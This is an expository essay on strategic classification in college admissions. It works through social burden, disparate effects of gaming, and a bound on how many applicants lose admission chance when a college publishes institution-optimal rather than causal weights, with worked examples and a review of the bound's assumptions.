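If a college keeps its admission standard fixed, applicants' unequal ability to respond doesn't reduce anyone's chance of admission. But a college that expects gaming has a reason to raise the standard. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure the effect on qualified people in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. Their *social burden* is the average of the lowest cost at which each qualified person could get accepted. It counts the full cost even for people who would give up because it is too high.

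Milli and colleagues assume that responses are pure gaming and that moving to a covariate profile with better prospects always costs something. Under these assumptions, if a rule is more accurate after people respond than the rule that ignores responses, it also imposes a greater social burden. They concede that this burden may be acceptable if the rule also leads unqualified people to improve.

The burden can also fall unequally. If every change costs one group κ times as much as another, and qualified people in both groups start from the same covariates, the first group's burden is κ times the second's. The gap is κ − 1 times the smaller burden, so it widens as the standard rises. A gap also appears when costs are equal but qualified members of one group start with lower scores. Milli and colleagues found this pattern in 301,536 American credit scores, where black borrowers who repaid their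 loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When they assumed a constant cost per point, raising the lending cutoff widened the gap in burden, though the size of the burden depends on the assumed cost.

In later experiments on real data, *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) found that burden tended to be highest for models of middling accuracy and was consistently lower for the most accurate ones. Models with similar accuracy also imposed quite different burdens. These results are consistent with the theorem because it compares different cutoffs for the same population and costs, while the experiments compare models trained under different conditions. Still, they mean that a college can't infer the burden of its rule from the rule's accuracy.

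*Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) points out that equal acceptance rates among qualified people aren't a reliable guide either. A rule might accept 80% of the qualified people in each of two groups, but the rejected 20% could be just below the cutoff in one group and far below it in the other.

*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) considers a college that wants to admit applicants according to their original covariates but has to use one rule for everyone, even though one group can game it more easily. The paper proves that under any sensible rule, the college may admit unqualified members of that group and reject qualified members of the other, but never the reverse.

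Bong (2026), in *Strategic Causal Policy Learning with Manipulable Eligibility*, gives an exact version for linear scores and quadratic costs. Suppose people deserve to pass if their original score is at least 0, and one group can profitably add up to 0.90 while the other can add only 0.35. An announced cutoff of 0.90 is exactly right for the first group, but members of the second need an original score of 0.55. A cutoff of 0.625, midway between 0.35 and 0.90, minimizes the largest error. The first group then needs an original score of only −0.275, while the second needs 0.275. No single cutoff is right for both groups, though a separate cutoff for each would be. Hu and colleagues rule out separate cutoffs because institutions can rarely treat people differently by group, especially where the law protects group membership.

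Hu and colleagues show that subsidising the group with higher costs can harm the applicants it is meant to help. In their main example, scores run from 0 to 1, and the true standard is 0.4 for the advantaged group and 0.3 for the disadvantaged one. Without a subsidy, the college's best cutoff is about 0.398. This classifies the disadvantaged group perfectly but wrongly admits advantaged applicants with original scores between 0.272 and 0.4. When the college can offer a subsidy, it chooses to pay 44% of the disadvantaged group's costs and raises the cutoff to 0.546. It then wrongly rejects disadvantaged applicants with original scores between 0.3 and 0.348, and those it admits pay more than before despite the subsidy. The college gains, but no applicant in either group does. Hu and colleagues note that a college can avoid this by offering the subsidy without changing whom it accepts.

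A college that fills a fixed number of places can't lower both groups' average chances in this way, because any place that one applicant loses goes to another. In the worked example, paying for tutors for the other half of the applicants would raise the cutoff to 1 and return both halves to the 50% chance they had when nobody responded, but everyone would now be working for that chance.

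## A bound on how many applicants lose admission chance

Vo and colleagues prove an upper bound on the share of applicants whose admission chance falls by more than a given amount when a college publishes the weights that suit it best, θ^AO, instead of the causal weights, θ\*.

### Why a college would depart from the causal weights

The notation θ^AO comes from Harris and colleagues, who used it for the weights that maximise the average later outcome of *all* applicants, admitted or not. That aim suits some institutions. Shavit and colleagues give the example of a teacher writing a test, who may care more about students learning the material than about ranking them accurately. But a college that turns people away never sees how they would have done, and Vo and colleagues assume that it cares only about the students it admits. Its weights then affect its success both by determining who gets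 in and by influencing what every applicant works on.

The average outcome of the admitted students has two parts. *Base performance* is how those students would have done if nobody had responded to the rule. It depends on θ because θ determines who is admitted. *Improvement* is γθᵀEEᵀθ\*, the change in actual outcome from effort. Since all applicants share E and γ, they improve by the same amount.

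The teacher keeps the whole class, so base performance is fixed and only improvement matters. The best weights then point in the direction of EEᵀθ\*. For a college that selects, Vo and colleagues assume that base performance is linear in the weights, α·θ + β. Each entry of α is the amount that one unit of a published weight adds to the base performance of the admitted students, and β is a constant. As before, the weights can have a length of at most 1. The college's best choice follows in three steps:

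1. Adding the two parts gives an average outcome of (α + γEEᵀθ\*)·θ + β.
2. The college can't change β, so it maximises the product of θ with the fixed vector α + γEEᵀθ\*.
3. That product is largest when θ has the full length of 1 and points in the same direction as the fixed vector.

The institution-optimal weights are therefore

θ^AO = (α + γEEᵀθ\*)/‖α + γEEᵀθ\*‖.

In this formula, α shifts the weights towards picking strong applicants, and γEEᵀθ\* shifts them towards motivating everyone. The more strongly applicants respond, the more the second term affects the weights.

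A numerical example shows the conflict. Vo and colleagues use causal weights of (0.4, 0.9) in one illustration, with an effort conversion matrix that has 2 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Here the first covariate is the test score and the second is school grades, so a unit of test preparation raises the test score by 2 and a unit of schoolwork raises grades by 1. Unlike in the earlier examples, the test has a real effect on later grades. The remaining figures are invented: γ is 0.5, the two baseline covariates are independent and standard normal, unobserved influences are unrelated to them, and the college admits the top half of applicants.

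The top half of a standard normal distribution averages about 0.8. For weights of length 1, base performance is therefore 0.8 times θ·θ\*, which makes α equal to 0.8θ\*. The table compares three choices of weights, all of length 1. The first row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Weights (test, grades) | Base performance | Improvement | Average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for selecting (0.41, 0.91) | 0.79 | 0.74 | 1.52 |
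| Best for motivating (0.87, 0.49) | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.55 |
| Best overall (0.69, 0.72) | 0.74 | 0.88 | 1.62 |

The college does best by giving the test more weight than its causal effect would justify, because test scores respond so well to effort. It admits a slightly weaker group than it could have, but it gains more from the extra work everyone does than it loses.

Vo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the college using a single rule to pursue two aims. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a system with more to adjust, in which people move through a series of classifiers of increasing difficulty and reward. The goal is to find designs that lead people to reach an arbitrarily high level by honest effort alone, even though gaming is always easier in the short term. An employer with several job grades could try this, but a college that makes one decision about each applicant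 has much less room to do so.

In Vo and colleagues' simulation, a college gains very little by departing from the causal weights. The simulated college admits the top half of its applicants, and the causal weight on the test is zero. Admitted students' average utility (their later grade average) was 2.530 under the estimated θ^AO and 2.511 under the estimated θ\*, each with a standard error of 0.006. The gap of 0.019 is less than 1% of the average. Weights from an ordinary regression on the admitted students also gave 2.511.

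All of that small gain comes from selection. In the simulation, test preparation raises only test scores and schoolwork raises only grades, so the causal weights already motivate applicants as well as any weights of the same length can. Putting some weight on the test helps the college because applicants from advantaged backgrounds have higher test scores and also do better at college for other reasons. If gaps this small were typical, requiring colleges to use θ\* would hardly hurt them. One simulated population isn't enough to show that they are typical, and in the invented example above the gap is about 0.10, or a tenth of a standard deviation of baseline outcomes.

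### When the two aims agree, and a proposed regulation

The conflict disappears if the weights that select the strongest applicants are also the ones that motivate best. Vo and colleagues express this with the condition

α = (k − γ)EEᵀθ\*, for some k > 0.

Substituting it into the formula for θ^AO leaves kEEᵀθ\* on top, and dividing by the length removes k:

θ^AO = EEᵀθ\*/‖EEᵀθ\*‖.

The college's best weights are then also the best for improvement. The same weights are best for both selection and motivation only if k is greater than γ. If k is between 0 and γ, α points the opposite way, so the weights that motivate best are the worst for selection. The college still does best with those weights, because motivation is the stronger effect. If k were negative, selection would be the stronger effect, and the college would publish weights that pick the strongest applicants but induce everyone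 to do things that lower their later grades.

Vo and colleagues propose that a regulator should rule out that last case by requiring

cos(θ^AO, EEᵀθ\*) > 0.

The cosine is positive when the angle between the two vectors is less than 90 degrees, or equivalently, when θᵀEEᵀθ\* is positive for the weights the college publishes. So the regulation requires that applicants' responses raise their actual outcomes. All three rules in the table meet this requirement, but the earlier rule that gave equal weights to test and grades would not.

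This is a fairly weak requirement. A college whose preferred weights fail could switch to weights that only just pass, under which applicants' efforts would hardly improve their later grades. The regulation also doesn't cover admission chances. Vo and colleagues want to prevent a college from rejecting people whom it could have admitted if it had given them the right incentives, but a college can still do this with a rule that has a positive cosine. Enforcing even this weak requirement requires the regulator to know EEᵀθ\*.

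### The bound and its proof

For admission chances, Vo and colleagues offer a separate result, which they call "bounded reduction". It compares the same applicant's chance under the two published rules, ξ(θ\*) and ξ(θ^AO), and assumes the following:

- All applicants have the same E and γ.
- The causal weights have a length of at most 1.
- α satisfies the condition above, so θ^AO is the rule that motivates best.
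- Baselines are normally distributed with mean zero, and the covariates are independent with the same standard deviation, σ.
- The admission function is increasing and Lipschitz with constant L, and it is the same function under both rules.

Then for any loss M greater than zero,

P(ξ(θ\*) − ξ(θ^AO) > M) ≤ Φ(−(M/L + λ)/(σ‖θ^AO − θ\*‖)).

Here λ is the *effort gain*, the part of the change in an applicant's score that comes from working differently under the two rules. The proof goes as follows:

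1. Under weights θ, an applicant with baseline b gets a score of ŷ(θ) = b·θ + γ‖Eᵀθ‖².
2. Subtracting the score under θ\* from the score under θ^AO gives b·(θ^AO − θ\*) + λ, where λ = γ(‖Eᵀθ^AO‖² − ‖Eᵀθ\*‖²). The first term depends on the applicant's baseline. The second is the same for everyone.
3. The effort gain can't be negative. Write u for Eᵀθ^AO and v for Eᵀθ\*. No weights of length up to 1 motivate better than θ^AO, and θ\* is within that length, so u·v ≥ ‖v‖². Since ‖u − v‖² can't be negative, ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² ≥ 2u·v ≥ 2‖v‖². Hence ‖u‖² ≥ ‖v‖², and λ ≥ 0.
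4. The admission function is increasing, so an applicant can lose chance only if their score is lower under θ^AO than under θ\*.
5. For such an applicant, the Lipschitz property limits the loss of chance to L times the fall in score, which is L(b·(θ\* − θ^AO) − λ).
6. A loss greater than M therefore requires b·(θ\* − θ^AO) to be greater than M/L + λ.
7. The quantity b·(θ\* − θ^AO) is a weighted sum of independent normal variables with mean zero. It is therefore normal itself, with mean zero and standard deviation σ‖θ^AO − θ\*‖. The probability that it exceeds M/L + λ is the right-hand side of the bound.

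Only the third step uses the condition on α. The inequality would hold even with a negative λ, but the bound would be much weaker. Nothing else in the proof depends on θ^AO being the college's best choice, so the same formula limits the losses from replacing any published rule with any other, provided that applicants share E and γ and the remaining assumptions hold.

### The bound in numbers

This example uses the causal weights and effort conversion matrix from the example above, again with γ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The vector EEᵀθ\* is (1.6, 0.9). Dividing it by its length of 1.836 gives θ^AO ≈ (0.872, 0.490), the weights in the table's second row. The bound assumes no conflict between selecting and motivating, so it uses these weights instead of the compromise in the third row.

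Two more quantities are needed:

- The distance between the rules, ‖θ^AO − θ\*‖, is about 0.625.
- ‖Eᵀθ^AO‖² is about 3.279 and ‖Eᵀθ\*‖² is 1.45, so the effort gain is 0.5 × (3.279 − 1.45) ≈ 0.914.

Suppose the college uses a logistic admission function, an S-shaped curve that gives a chance of 1/(1 + e^(−ŷ)). It is steepest at a score of zero, where its slope is 1/4, so L = 1/4. For a loss of more than 10 percentage points, M/L is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, and the bound is

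Φ(−(0.4 + 0.914)/0.625) ≈ Φ(−2.10) ≈ 1.8%.

At most 1.8% of applicants lose more than 10 points of admission chance because the college published θ^AO rather than θ\*. This limit is low mostly because of the effort gain. If λ were zero, the limit would be 26%.

| Loss of admission chance | Largest share of applicants | Largest share if λ were zero |
|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 7.2% | 50% |
| More than 5 points | 3.7% | 37% |
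| More than 10 points | 1.8% | 26% |
| More than 20 points | 0.3% | 10% |
| More than 30 points | 0.04% | 2.7% |

The effort gain has such a large effect because it raises everyone's score while the college doesn't change its admission function. In this example, the average chance of admission is about 65% under θ\* and about 80% under θ^AO. Few applicants lose admission chance because the college admits many more people, which a college with a fixed number of places can't do.

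This also explains why the limit on losses above 10 points falls from 1.8% to about 0.02% if applicants respond twice as strongly, with γ = 1. Making people work harder for admission seems to protect them only because the college rewards every extra point. The limit rises to 15% if baselines are twice as spread out.

Publishing θ^AO lowers nobody's chance of admission compared with using it in secret. If nobody had responded to the secret rule, publishing it raises every applicant's predicted outcome by γ‖Eᵀθ^AO‖² ≈ 1.64 and their actual outcome by γ(θ^AO)ᵀEEᵀθ\* ≈ 0.92, so the forecast overstates the real improvement by 0.72. Publishing θ\* instead would have raised both outcomes by about 0.73, and the effort gain is the difference between 1.64 and 0.73. The losses that the bound limits therefore come entirely from choosing one set of weights over another. An applicant can have a worse chance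 than under a published θ\* and still have a better chance than when θ^AO was secret.

### How close the bound comes to the real share

The first row of the table is exact for this example, because an increasing admission function lowers the chances of exactly those applicants whose scores fall. The other rows are only upper limits, because the proof applies the admission function's steepest slope everywhere, whereas a logistic curve is much flatter for applicants who are already likely to get in. A direct calculation for the logistic function gives about 0.9% of applicants losing more than 10 points, half of what the bound allows.

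Vo and colleagues don't report how many applicants have a lower chance of admission under θ^AO than under θ\*, or by how much. In their simulations with a single college, they measured the average outcome of admitted students and the accuracy of the college's estimates of the causal weights. They measured the same things in further runs, where they let applicants differ in E or replaced the straight-line relation between baselines and covariates with a curve.

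The simulated college couldn't have tested the bound, because it doesn't meet the bound's conditions. It admits by a hard cutoff, and its applicants' baselines are drawn from two groups with different averages. It also appears to violate the condition on α. If that condition held, θ^AO would point in the same direction as EEᵀθ\*, which in the simulation is also the direction of θ\*. Vo and colleagues scaled both sets of weights to the same length, so the two rules would have been identical and produced equal utilities, but the utilities were 2.530 and 2.511. The bound therefore rests on its proof, which is sound under the stated assumptions. Vo and colleagues also extend the bound to colleges with rivals, under further conditions.

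### Who loses, and how much

The bound limits the share of applicants who lose admission chance to 1.8%, but it doesn't identify them. The sixth step of the proof indicates that they are the applicants for whom b·(θ\* − θ^AO) is large. In the example, this quantity is −0.47 times the baseline test score plus 0.41 times baseline grades, so the applicants who lose have weak test scores and strong grades.

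The losses can therefore be concentrated in one part of the pool. Among applicants whose baseline test score is 1.5 standard deviations below average, at most about 7% can lose more than 10 points, compared with practically none of those equally far above average. If a school or region produces many students with good grades and poor test scores, far more than 1.8% of its applicants could lose that much.

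Under θ\*, an applicant whose test score is two standard deviations below average and whose grades are two above has a score of 1.73 and an 85% chance of admission. Under θ^AO, the same applicant's score is 0.88 and their chance is 71%, even though they make the best possible response to each rule.

Applicants with more extreme baselines lose more, and the bound does not limit the size of their losses. At most 36 applicants in 100,000 lose more than 30 points, but those 36 could lose 31 points or 90. A normal distribution has no largest value, so in the model an applicant with a sufficiently lopsided baseline can go from near-certain admission to near-certain rejection. A college worried about its worst-treated applicants would need to look at real baselines, because the average share gives very little information about those applicants.

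The bound also leaves out the cost of effort. In the model's units, responding to θ^AO costs each applicant 0.41, compared with 0.18 for θ\*. An applicant whose chance rises by only a point or two under θ^AO might well prefer θ\*. Institutions that plan around people's responses can also harm them in hiring. *Learning in Reverse Causal Strategic Environments with Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (Somerstep et al., 2024) models an employer that chooses its hiring policy in anticipation of how workers will respond. In the paper's model with more sophisticated wages and costs, that employer reduces workers' total welfare and fails to prevent discrimination.

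### Whether the loss is unjust

Vo and colleagues call the loss of chance unjust because θ^AO relies on incorrect predictions. The clearest example is the applicant with weak test scores and strong grades. Suppose another applicant has average grades and a test score one standard deviation above average. According to the causal weights, the applicant with strong grades will do better at university by 0.6, and both will improve by the same amount through effort. Under θ\*, the applicant with strong grades has an 85% chance of admission and the other has a 75% chance. Under θ^AO, their chances are 71% and 92%, so the applicant who would do worse at university is more likely to be admitted.

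But θ^AO passes the fairness test that Harris and colleagues propose. Under this test, two applicants' scores may differ by no more than the sum of the distance between their baselines in the covariates that affect the outcome and the difference in their ability to change those covariates. Weights can fail the test by rewarding covariates that don't affect the outcome. In the example, though, both covariates affect it, everyone has the same E, and θ^AO has a length of 1, so two applicants' scores can't be further apart than their baselines. The test limits how differently a college may treat similar applicants, but it doesn't require the college to rank applicants by how well they will do.

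So the charge of injustice needs a further principle. Ranking applicants by their prospects isn't quite the right one, because causal weights don't always give the best forecast, and even θ\* can rank the applicant with better prospects lower. θ\* is the fair standard only if a college should credit applicants for what their covariates *do* for their later performance, rather than for what those covariates reveal about their background. Many people would accept that principle for family wealth. It is harder to accept for a trait like curiosity, which is also unobserved and which a test score might reveal.

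## The assumptions behind the bound, one at a time

In the running example, at most 1.8% of applicants lose more than 10 percentage points of admission chance when the college publishes θ^AO instead of θ\*. This limit depends on assumptions about how the college admits, who applies and how applicants respond. It barely changes if some of these assumptions fail, but rises above 70% if others do.

The proof depends on one number for each applicant, b·(θ\* − θ^AO). This *baseline loss* is the score that the applicant's baseline loses when the college publishes θ^AO instead of θ\*. In the example, baseline losses average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.625. The change in applicants' effort adds λ = 0.914 to everyone's score, so an applicant's score falls only if their baseline loss exceeds 0.914. The logistic admission function has a maximum slope of L = 1/4, so losing more than 10 percentage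 points of admission chance requires a baseline loss above 0.4 + 0.914 = 1.314. Each variation below changes one thing and keeps the other numbers the same.

### A monotone and Lipschitz admission function

Monotonicity does most of the work. It is enough on its own for the 7.2% limit on losses of any size:

P(ξ(θ\*) > ξ(θ^AO)) ≤ Φ(−λ/(σ‖θ^AO − θ\*‖)).

This limit doesn't involve L, so it also holds for a hard cutoff. Suppose the college admits everyone who scores at least 1. The only applicants who lose are those who would reach 1 under θ\* but not under θ^AO. They make up about 0.8% of the pool, but each goes from certain admission to certain rejection.

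The proof uses the Lipschitz constant L only to limit the size of a loss. As the admission function gets steeper, M/L shrinks towards zero, and the bound on the share of applicants who lose more than any given amount rises towards 7.2%. For example, exam noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 smooths a cutoff into a curve with L of about 0.8. At most 4.8% of applicants can then lose more than 10 points.

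Monotonicity is much harder to replace. It fails if, for instance, an employer turns away people who look overqualified and likely to leave. A higher score can then lower someone's chance, so the gain from effort no longer protects anyone against a loss. The Lipschitz property still implies that an applicant can lose more than 10 points only if their score changes by more than 0.4 in either direction. But about 81% of applicants' scores change that much, mostly upwards, so the limit is almost useless.

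### An admission function that stays the same

The proof converts both scores into chances with the same admission function. Ranking selection breaks this assumption, because an applicant's chance then depends on everyone else's score. When everyone responds equally, the effort gain cancels out, and an applicant's chance is

ξ(θ) = Φ(b·θ/(σ‖θ‖)),

which depends only on how many standard deviations their baseline score is above the average. The difference between an applicant's standardised scores under the two rules is normal with mean zero. Half of all applicants therefore lose some chance, however much the new rule motivates them.

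Ranking also makes large losses common. By direct calculation, about 27% of applicants in the example lose more than 10 points, compared with a limit of 1.8% under the fixed standard. A similar proof gives a replacement bound for ranking selection:

P(ξ(θ\*) − ξ(θ^AO) > M) ≤ Φ(−√(2π)·M/r),

where r is the distance between the two weight vectors after scaling each to length 1. Here r is about 0.63, and the limit for losses above 10 points is 35%. If the college instead admits exactly the top half, about 10% of applicants lose a place that they would have had under θ\*, and another 10% gain one.

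A college may also use a fixed curve for a year and then move it when too many applicants do well. If it shifts the logistic curve up by λ to stop its intake from growing, it cancels the whole effort gain. At most 26% of applicants can then lose more than 10 points, the same limit as when λ is zero.

Vo and colleagues describe ranking selection as common in practice, and their method for estimating θ\* requires it, but their bound requires a fixed function. A college that wanted to use both the method and the bound would have to rank its applicants until it had learned θ\* and then switch to a fixed standard.

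### When the only difference is scale

The bound can also include losses that come only from larger weights. Suppose that E is the identity matrix, so one unit of either activity raises its own covariate by one, and that θ\* is (0, 0.5), the causal weights in Vo and colleagues' simulation. The formula for θ^AO always produces a vector of length 1, so it gives (0, 1). Both rules put all their weight on grades and none on the test, but θ^AO gives grades twice as much weight.

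With γ = 0.5 and σ = 1, an applicant whose baseline grades are b scores 0.5b + 0.125 under θ\* and b + 0.5 under θ^AO. The second score is lower for the 23% of applicants with b below −0.75. With a fixed standard, these applicants become less likely to be admitted, because doubling the weight on grades puts below-average grades further below the standard. With ranking selection, nobody's chance changes, because both rules put applicants in the same order.

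The college could probably remove any injustice in the fixed-standard case by adjusting the standard to the new scale. Anyone comparing two rules should therefore either give the weight vectors the same length, as Vo and colleagues do in their simulation, or state whether and how the standard changes.

The bound also assumes that θ\* has length at most 1. If the causal weights in the running example were twice as large, θ\* would motivate applicants more than θ^AO does, because the formula would still cap θ^AO at length 1. The effort gain would then be −1.26, and the limit on losses above 10 points would be 74%.

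### Normally distributed baselines

The proof assumes that baselines are normally distributed, but it uses this assumption only in its last step, to convert the threshold of 1.314 into a share of applicants. Unobserved influences on later grades can have any distribution because they don't enter the score. The proof also assumes that baselines average zero and that the covariates are independent and have equal variance.

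If baselines have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the limit becomes

Φ(−(M/L + λ + μ·d)/√(dᵀΣd)), with d = θ^AO − θ\*.

The table applies this formula to several kinds of baseline. Its last two rows drop normality and use more general inequalities.

| Baselines (test, grades) | Largest share losing more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.8% |
| A group with mean (−1, 1) | 24% |
| A group with mean (−1, −1) | 2.2% |
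| Correlation of −0.5 between covariates | 4.3% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between covariates | 0.15% |
| Baseline losses symmetric with a single peak | 5% |
| Baseline losses of any shape | 18% |

A group that is one standard deviation behind on the test but one ahead on grades has an average baseline loss of 0.88, which nearly cancels the effort gain, and 48% of the group lose some chance of admission. A group that is equally far behind on both covariates faces hardly more risk than the average applicant, because its gain from the lower weight on grades almost offsets its loss on the test. A limit for the whole pool can therefore hide heavy losses in a group with an unbalanced profile, and comparing groups by overall attainment wouldn't reveal those losses either.

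The correlation between test scores and grades matters because the applicants who lose have weak test scores and strong grades. If the two rise and fall together, as they will when family background affects both, fewer applicants fit this profile and the bound falls. Assuming independence then gives a bound that is higher than necessary but still valid. However, the correlation can be lower among applicants than in the whole population. If students with both low test scores and low grades don't apply, the remaining students with weak test scores tend to have good grades.

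The 18% figure comes from Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known mean and variance. For a variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, the probability of a value of k or more is at most s²/(s² + k²), which here is 0.39/(0.39 + 1.73). For losses of any size, the same inequality gives 32% instead of 7.2%.

A population can reach the Cantelli limit if 18% of applicants share the same large baseline loss and everyone else has the same small baseline gain. This could roughly describe a pool in which one type of school gives high grades but does little to prepare students for the test. If the distribution of baseline losses is symmetric around zero with a single peak, Gauss's inequality lowers the limit to 5%.

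If everyone responds equally, a college may not need any of these inequalities. Effort adds the same amount to each applicant's covariates, so the college could subtract that amount and count the applicants with a baseline loss above 1.314. That count would be wrong if applicants responded unequally, because the college couldn't tell a strong baseline from a strong response.

### The same people with the same baselines

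The proof assumes that each applicant has the same baseline and E under both rules, and that the same people apply under both. These assumptions are reasonable for a change announced a few months before a deadline, but less so for a rule that lasts for years.

*Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which a school's decision this year changes how hard it is for later applicants to respond. The school doesn't know the exact effect when it decides. In the running example, a heavy weight on the test might attract better tutors, so that a unit of preparation raises the test score by 2.5 instead of 2. The effort gain would grow, and the limit would fall from 1.8% to 0.03%. But if high schools also cut coursework to make room for test practice, baseline grades would fall. Without the tutoring effect, a drop of half a standard deviation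 would raise the limit to 4.3%.

The rule can also change who applies. Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues (2024), in *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection*, study people who can't change their covariates and decide only whether to apply. A firm uses a classifier to choose which applicants may take a costly but accurate test, and it hires everyone who passes. Candidates don't know in advance whether the classifier will let them through or whether they are qualified. The firm publishes the classifier's *precision* for each group of candidates, which is the share of those let through who are qualified. A job is worth 1, and candidates apply if their group's precision is at least the cost of the test.

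Suppose 30% of a group are qualified and the test costs 0.5. The group's precision is at least 0.5 exactly when the classifier is at least 70% accurate for that group. Above that level the whole group applies, and below it nobody does. Horowitz and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the firm can choose for each group whether its members apply.

They propose limiting this power by imposing an independence requirement on the classifier. Whether one group applies before another would then depend only on the share of qualified people in each. A government that wanted more applicants from one group could subsidise its members' test costs.

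Self-selection affects the bound in two ways. In the simpler case, people don't apply if they see that their chances are too low. They then can't be admitted, so the chance of admission drops abruptly to zero at some score. It is still monotone in the score but no longer Lipschitz.

Suppose nobody in the running example applies with less than an even chance. About 0.4% of people would apply under θ\* but not under θ^AO, and each of them loses at least 50 points. The original bound would allow fewer than two people in a million to lose more than 50 points. The limit of 7.2% on losses of any size still holds, because nobody stops applying unless their score falls.

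In the model of Horowitz and colleagues, people decide whether to apply by looking at figures for their group. Someone whose own score would rise under θ^AO may then decide not to apply because the new rule has lower precision for the group as a whole. This breaks monotonicity, so even the 7.2% limit no longer holds. To replace it, a college would need data on people who considered applying but didn't, which its admission records won't contain.

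### Equal responses

Vo and colleagues assume that all applicants have the same E and γ, and therefore the same effort gain. They do this to keep the analysis manageable, since selection would otherwise make many of the variables depend on one another. Much of the field instead assumes that applicants differ. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), for instance, says it is common to assume that costs differ between groups and between types of action.

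If applicants differ, each has an effort gain based on their own E and γ. The gain can be negative for some applicants even if θ^AO motivates the average applicant as well as possible. The table gives the limit for several kinds of applicant, with the two rules unchanged. The last two rows cover mistakes in how applicants read or react to the rule.

| Applicant | Effort gain | Largest share losing more than 10 points |
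|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 0.91 | 1.8% |
| Gains 1 from a unit of either activity | 0.02 | 25% |
| Can't respond to either rule | 0 | 26% |
| Gains 1 from test preparation, 2 from schoolwork | −0.84 | 76% |
| Sees the weights as more equal than they are | 0.73 | 3.6% |
| Gives up under θ^AO but not under θ\* | −0.73 | 70% |

When baselines have the same distribution in every group, the limit for the whole pool is the average of the groups' limits, weighted by group size. If half the applicants respond as in the example and half can't respond at all, the limit is about 14%. The result is worse if the applicants who gain least from test preparation also have weak test scores and strong grades, since both put them at a disadvantage.

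In Vo and colleagues' simulations with unequal E, the estimates of θ\* generally became less accurate as applicants differed more, and the college gained less from using θ^AO. Their methods still did no worse than the alternatives. These runs don't measure how quickly the limit on lost admission chances stops holding, though the table suggests it can happen quickly.

### Rational and fully informed responses

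Applicants with the same E may still make different efforts if they misread the weights or react to them in other ways. If an applicant responds to perceived weights w instead of θ, their effort is γEᵀw, which raises their score by γwᵀEEᵀθ. The bound still holds if this expression replaces γ‖Eᵀθ‖² for each rule, so the effect on the bound depends on how perceived weights differ from published ones.

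People seem to perceive a rule differently even when they see its exact weights. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Kenya in which Björkegren and others paid participants if a phone app classified them as high earners. Participants who saw the app's weights tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who didn't see them often moved in the wrong direction.

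Random misreading of this kind weakens the bound but doesn't remove it. Suppose each applicant misjudges each weight by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, drawn separately for each rule. The average effort gain stays the same, but the change in score varies more between applicants, and the limit rises from 1.8% to 3.8%. Jagadeesan and colleagues' stronger criticisms, about jumps and gaps in the distribution of covariates, apply to applicants who care only about passing a cutoff, not to the linear model, in which every extra point has value.

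People also err in a consistent direction. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 people to advise a relative on preparing a college application. Participants saw a bar chart of the true weights and divided 10 hours between improving a résumé and a cover letter. Some also had an interview and a LinkedIn profile to improve. Each extra block of hours on one item brought smaller gains.

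When two items had similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best division. When the weights were unequal, only 5 of 24 did, and with four unequal items, only 1 of 24 did. With two unequal items, participants spent on average about two hours less than the optimal eight on the more important one. Most of them acted as if the weights were closer together than they were.

Suppose that applicants in the running example see each weight as halfway between its true value and the average of the two. They then do too little test preparation under θ^AO and too much under θ\*. The effort gain falls to 0.73, and the limit doubles to 3.6%. This change is modest given how few people in the experiment found the best answer, because applicants with a distorted view of the weights still put much of their effort in the right place. But the experiment was a short online survey with a hypothetical ten-hour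 budget, which is very different from two years of schoolwork, and real applicants may have teachers or tutors to correct them.

The bound is more vulnerable to applicants who give up. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) models applicants' responses with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices. In this model, applicants weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge results against a personal reference point, and overestimate small probabilities while underestimating large ones. Some make no effort even when it would be worthwhile, and others do more than they need to.

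A college that expects applicants to respond rationally may raise its cutoff to offset effort they never make, and so reject qualified people. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. The college may also set its cutoff too low for applicants who make more effort than it expected, which they call under-defence.

In simulations on six datasets, classifiers trained for rational applicants lost between 5.5 and 8.4 percentage points of accuracy when applicants behaved in these ways. A classifier trained for the biased responses did better on all six, partly because the simulated applicants had the kinds of bias it was designed for. When applicants were fully rational, this classifier did worse on three of the six. The model also assumes that people judge their chances from past results instead of reading the rule, so it may exaggerate the errors of applicants who can see the weights.

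θ^AO can itself reduce admission chances by discouraging applicants. An applicant with weak test scores who would have worked hard under θ\* may see the heavy weight on the test and stop trying. That applicant loses the 0.73 points that effort would have added under θ\*, with no offsetting gain. Up to 70% of such applicants can lose more than 10 points, and they are likely the same people whose baselines the change already lowers.

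Applicants may also ask a chatbot what to work on. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared advice from three OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, with the responses that theory predicts. They used the same kind of effort conversion matrix and quadratic cost as Vo and colleagues. In each of five settings, including law school admissions, they simulated 1,000 people who followed advice the models gave without seeing the decision rule.

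On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response, and sometimes more. But the advice varied more between individuals and spread effort more evenly across covariates. If real applicants followed such advice, the average effort gain in the bound might be about right, with individual gains varying around it, much as they would with random misreading. The study involved no human applicants, so it can't show how many would follow the advice.

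### Agreement between selecting and motivating

The inequality holds for any two published rules, so it doesn't need the condition on α, under which the weights that motivate best are also the college's best overall. The condition guarantees only that λ isn't negative when the college moves from θ\* to θ^AO. Without it, anyone who knows E and γ can calculate λ and check whether it is negative.

The compromise rule from the earlier example, (0.69, 0.72), violates the condition because it balances selecting applicants against motivating them. If a college with the logistic admission function published this rule instead of θ\*, the effort gain would be 0.49, which is smaller than before, but the rule is also much closer to θ\*. At most 0.4% of applicants could lose more than 10 points, a stricter limit than when the condition holds.

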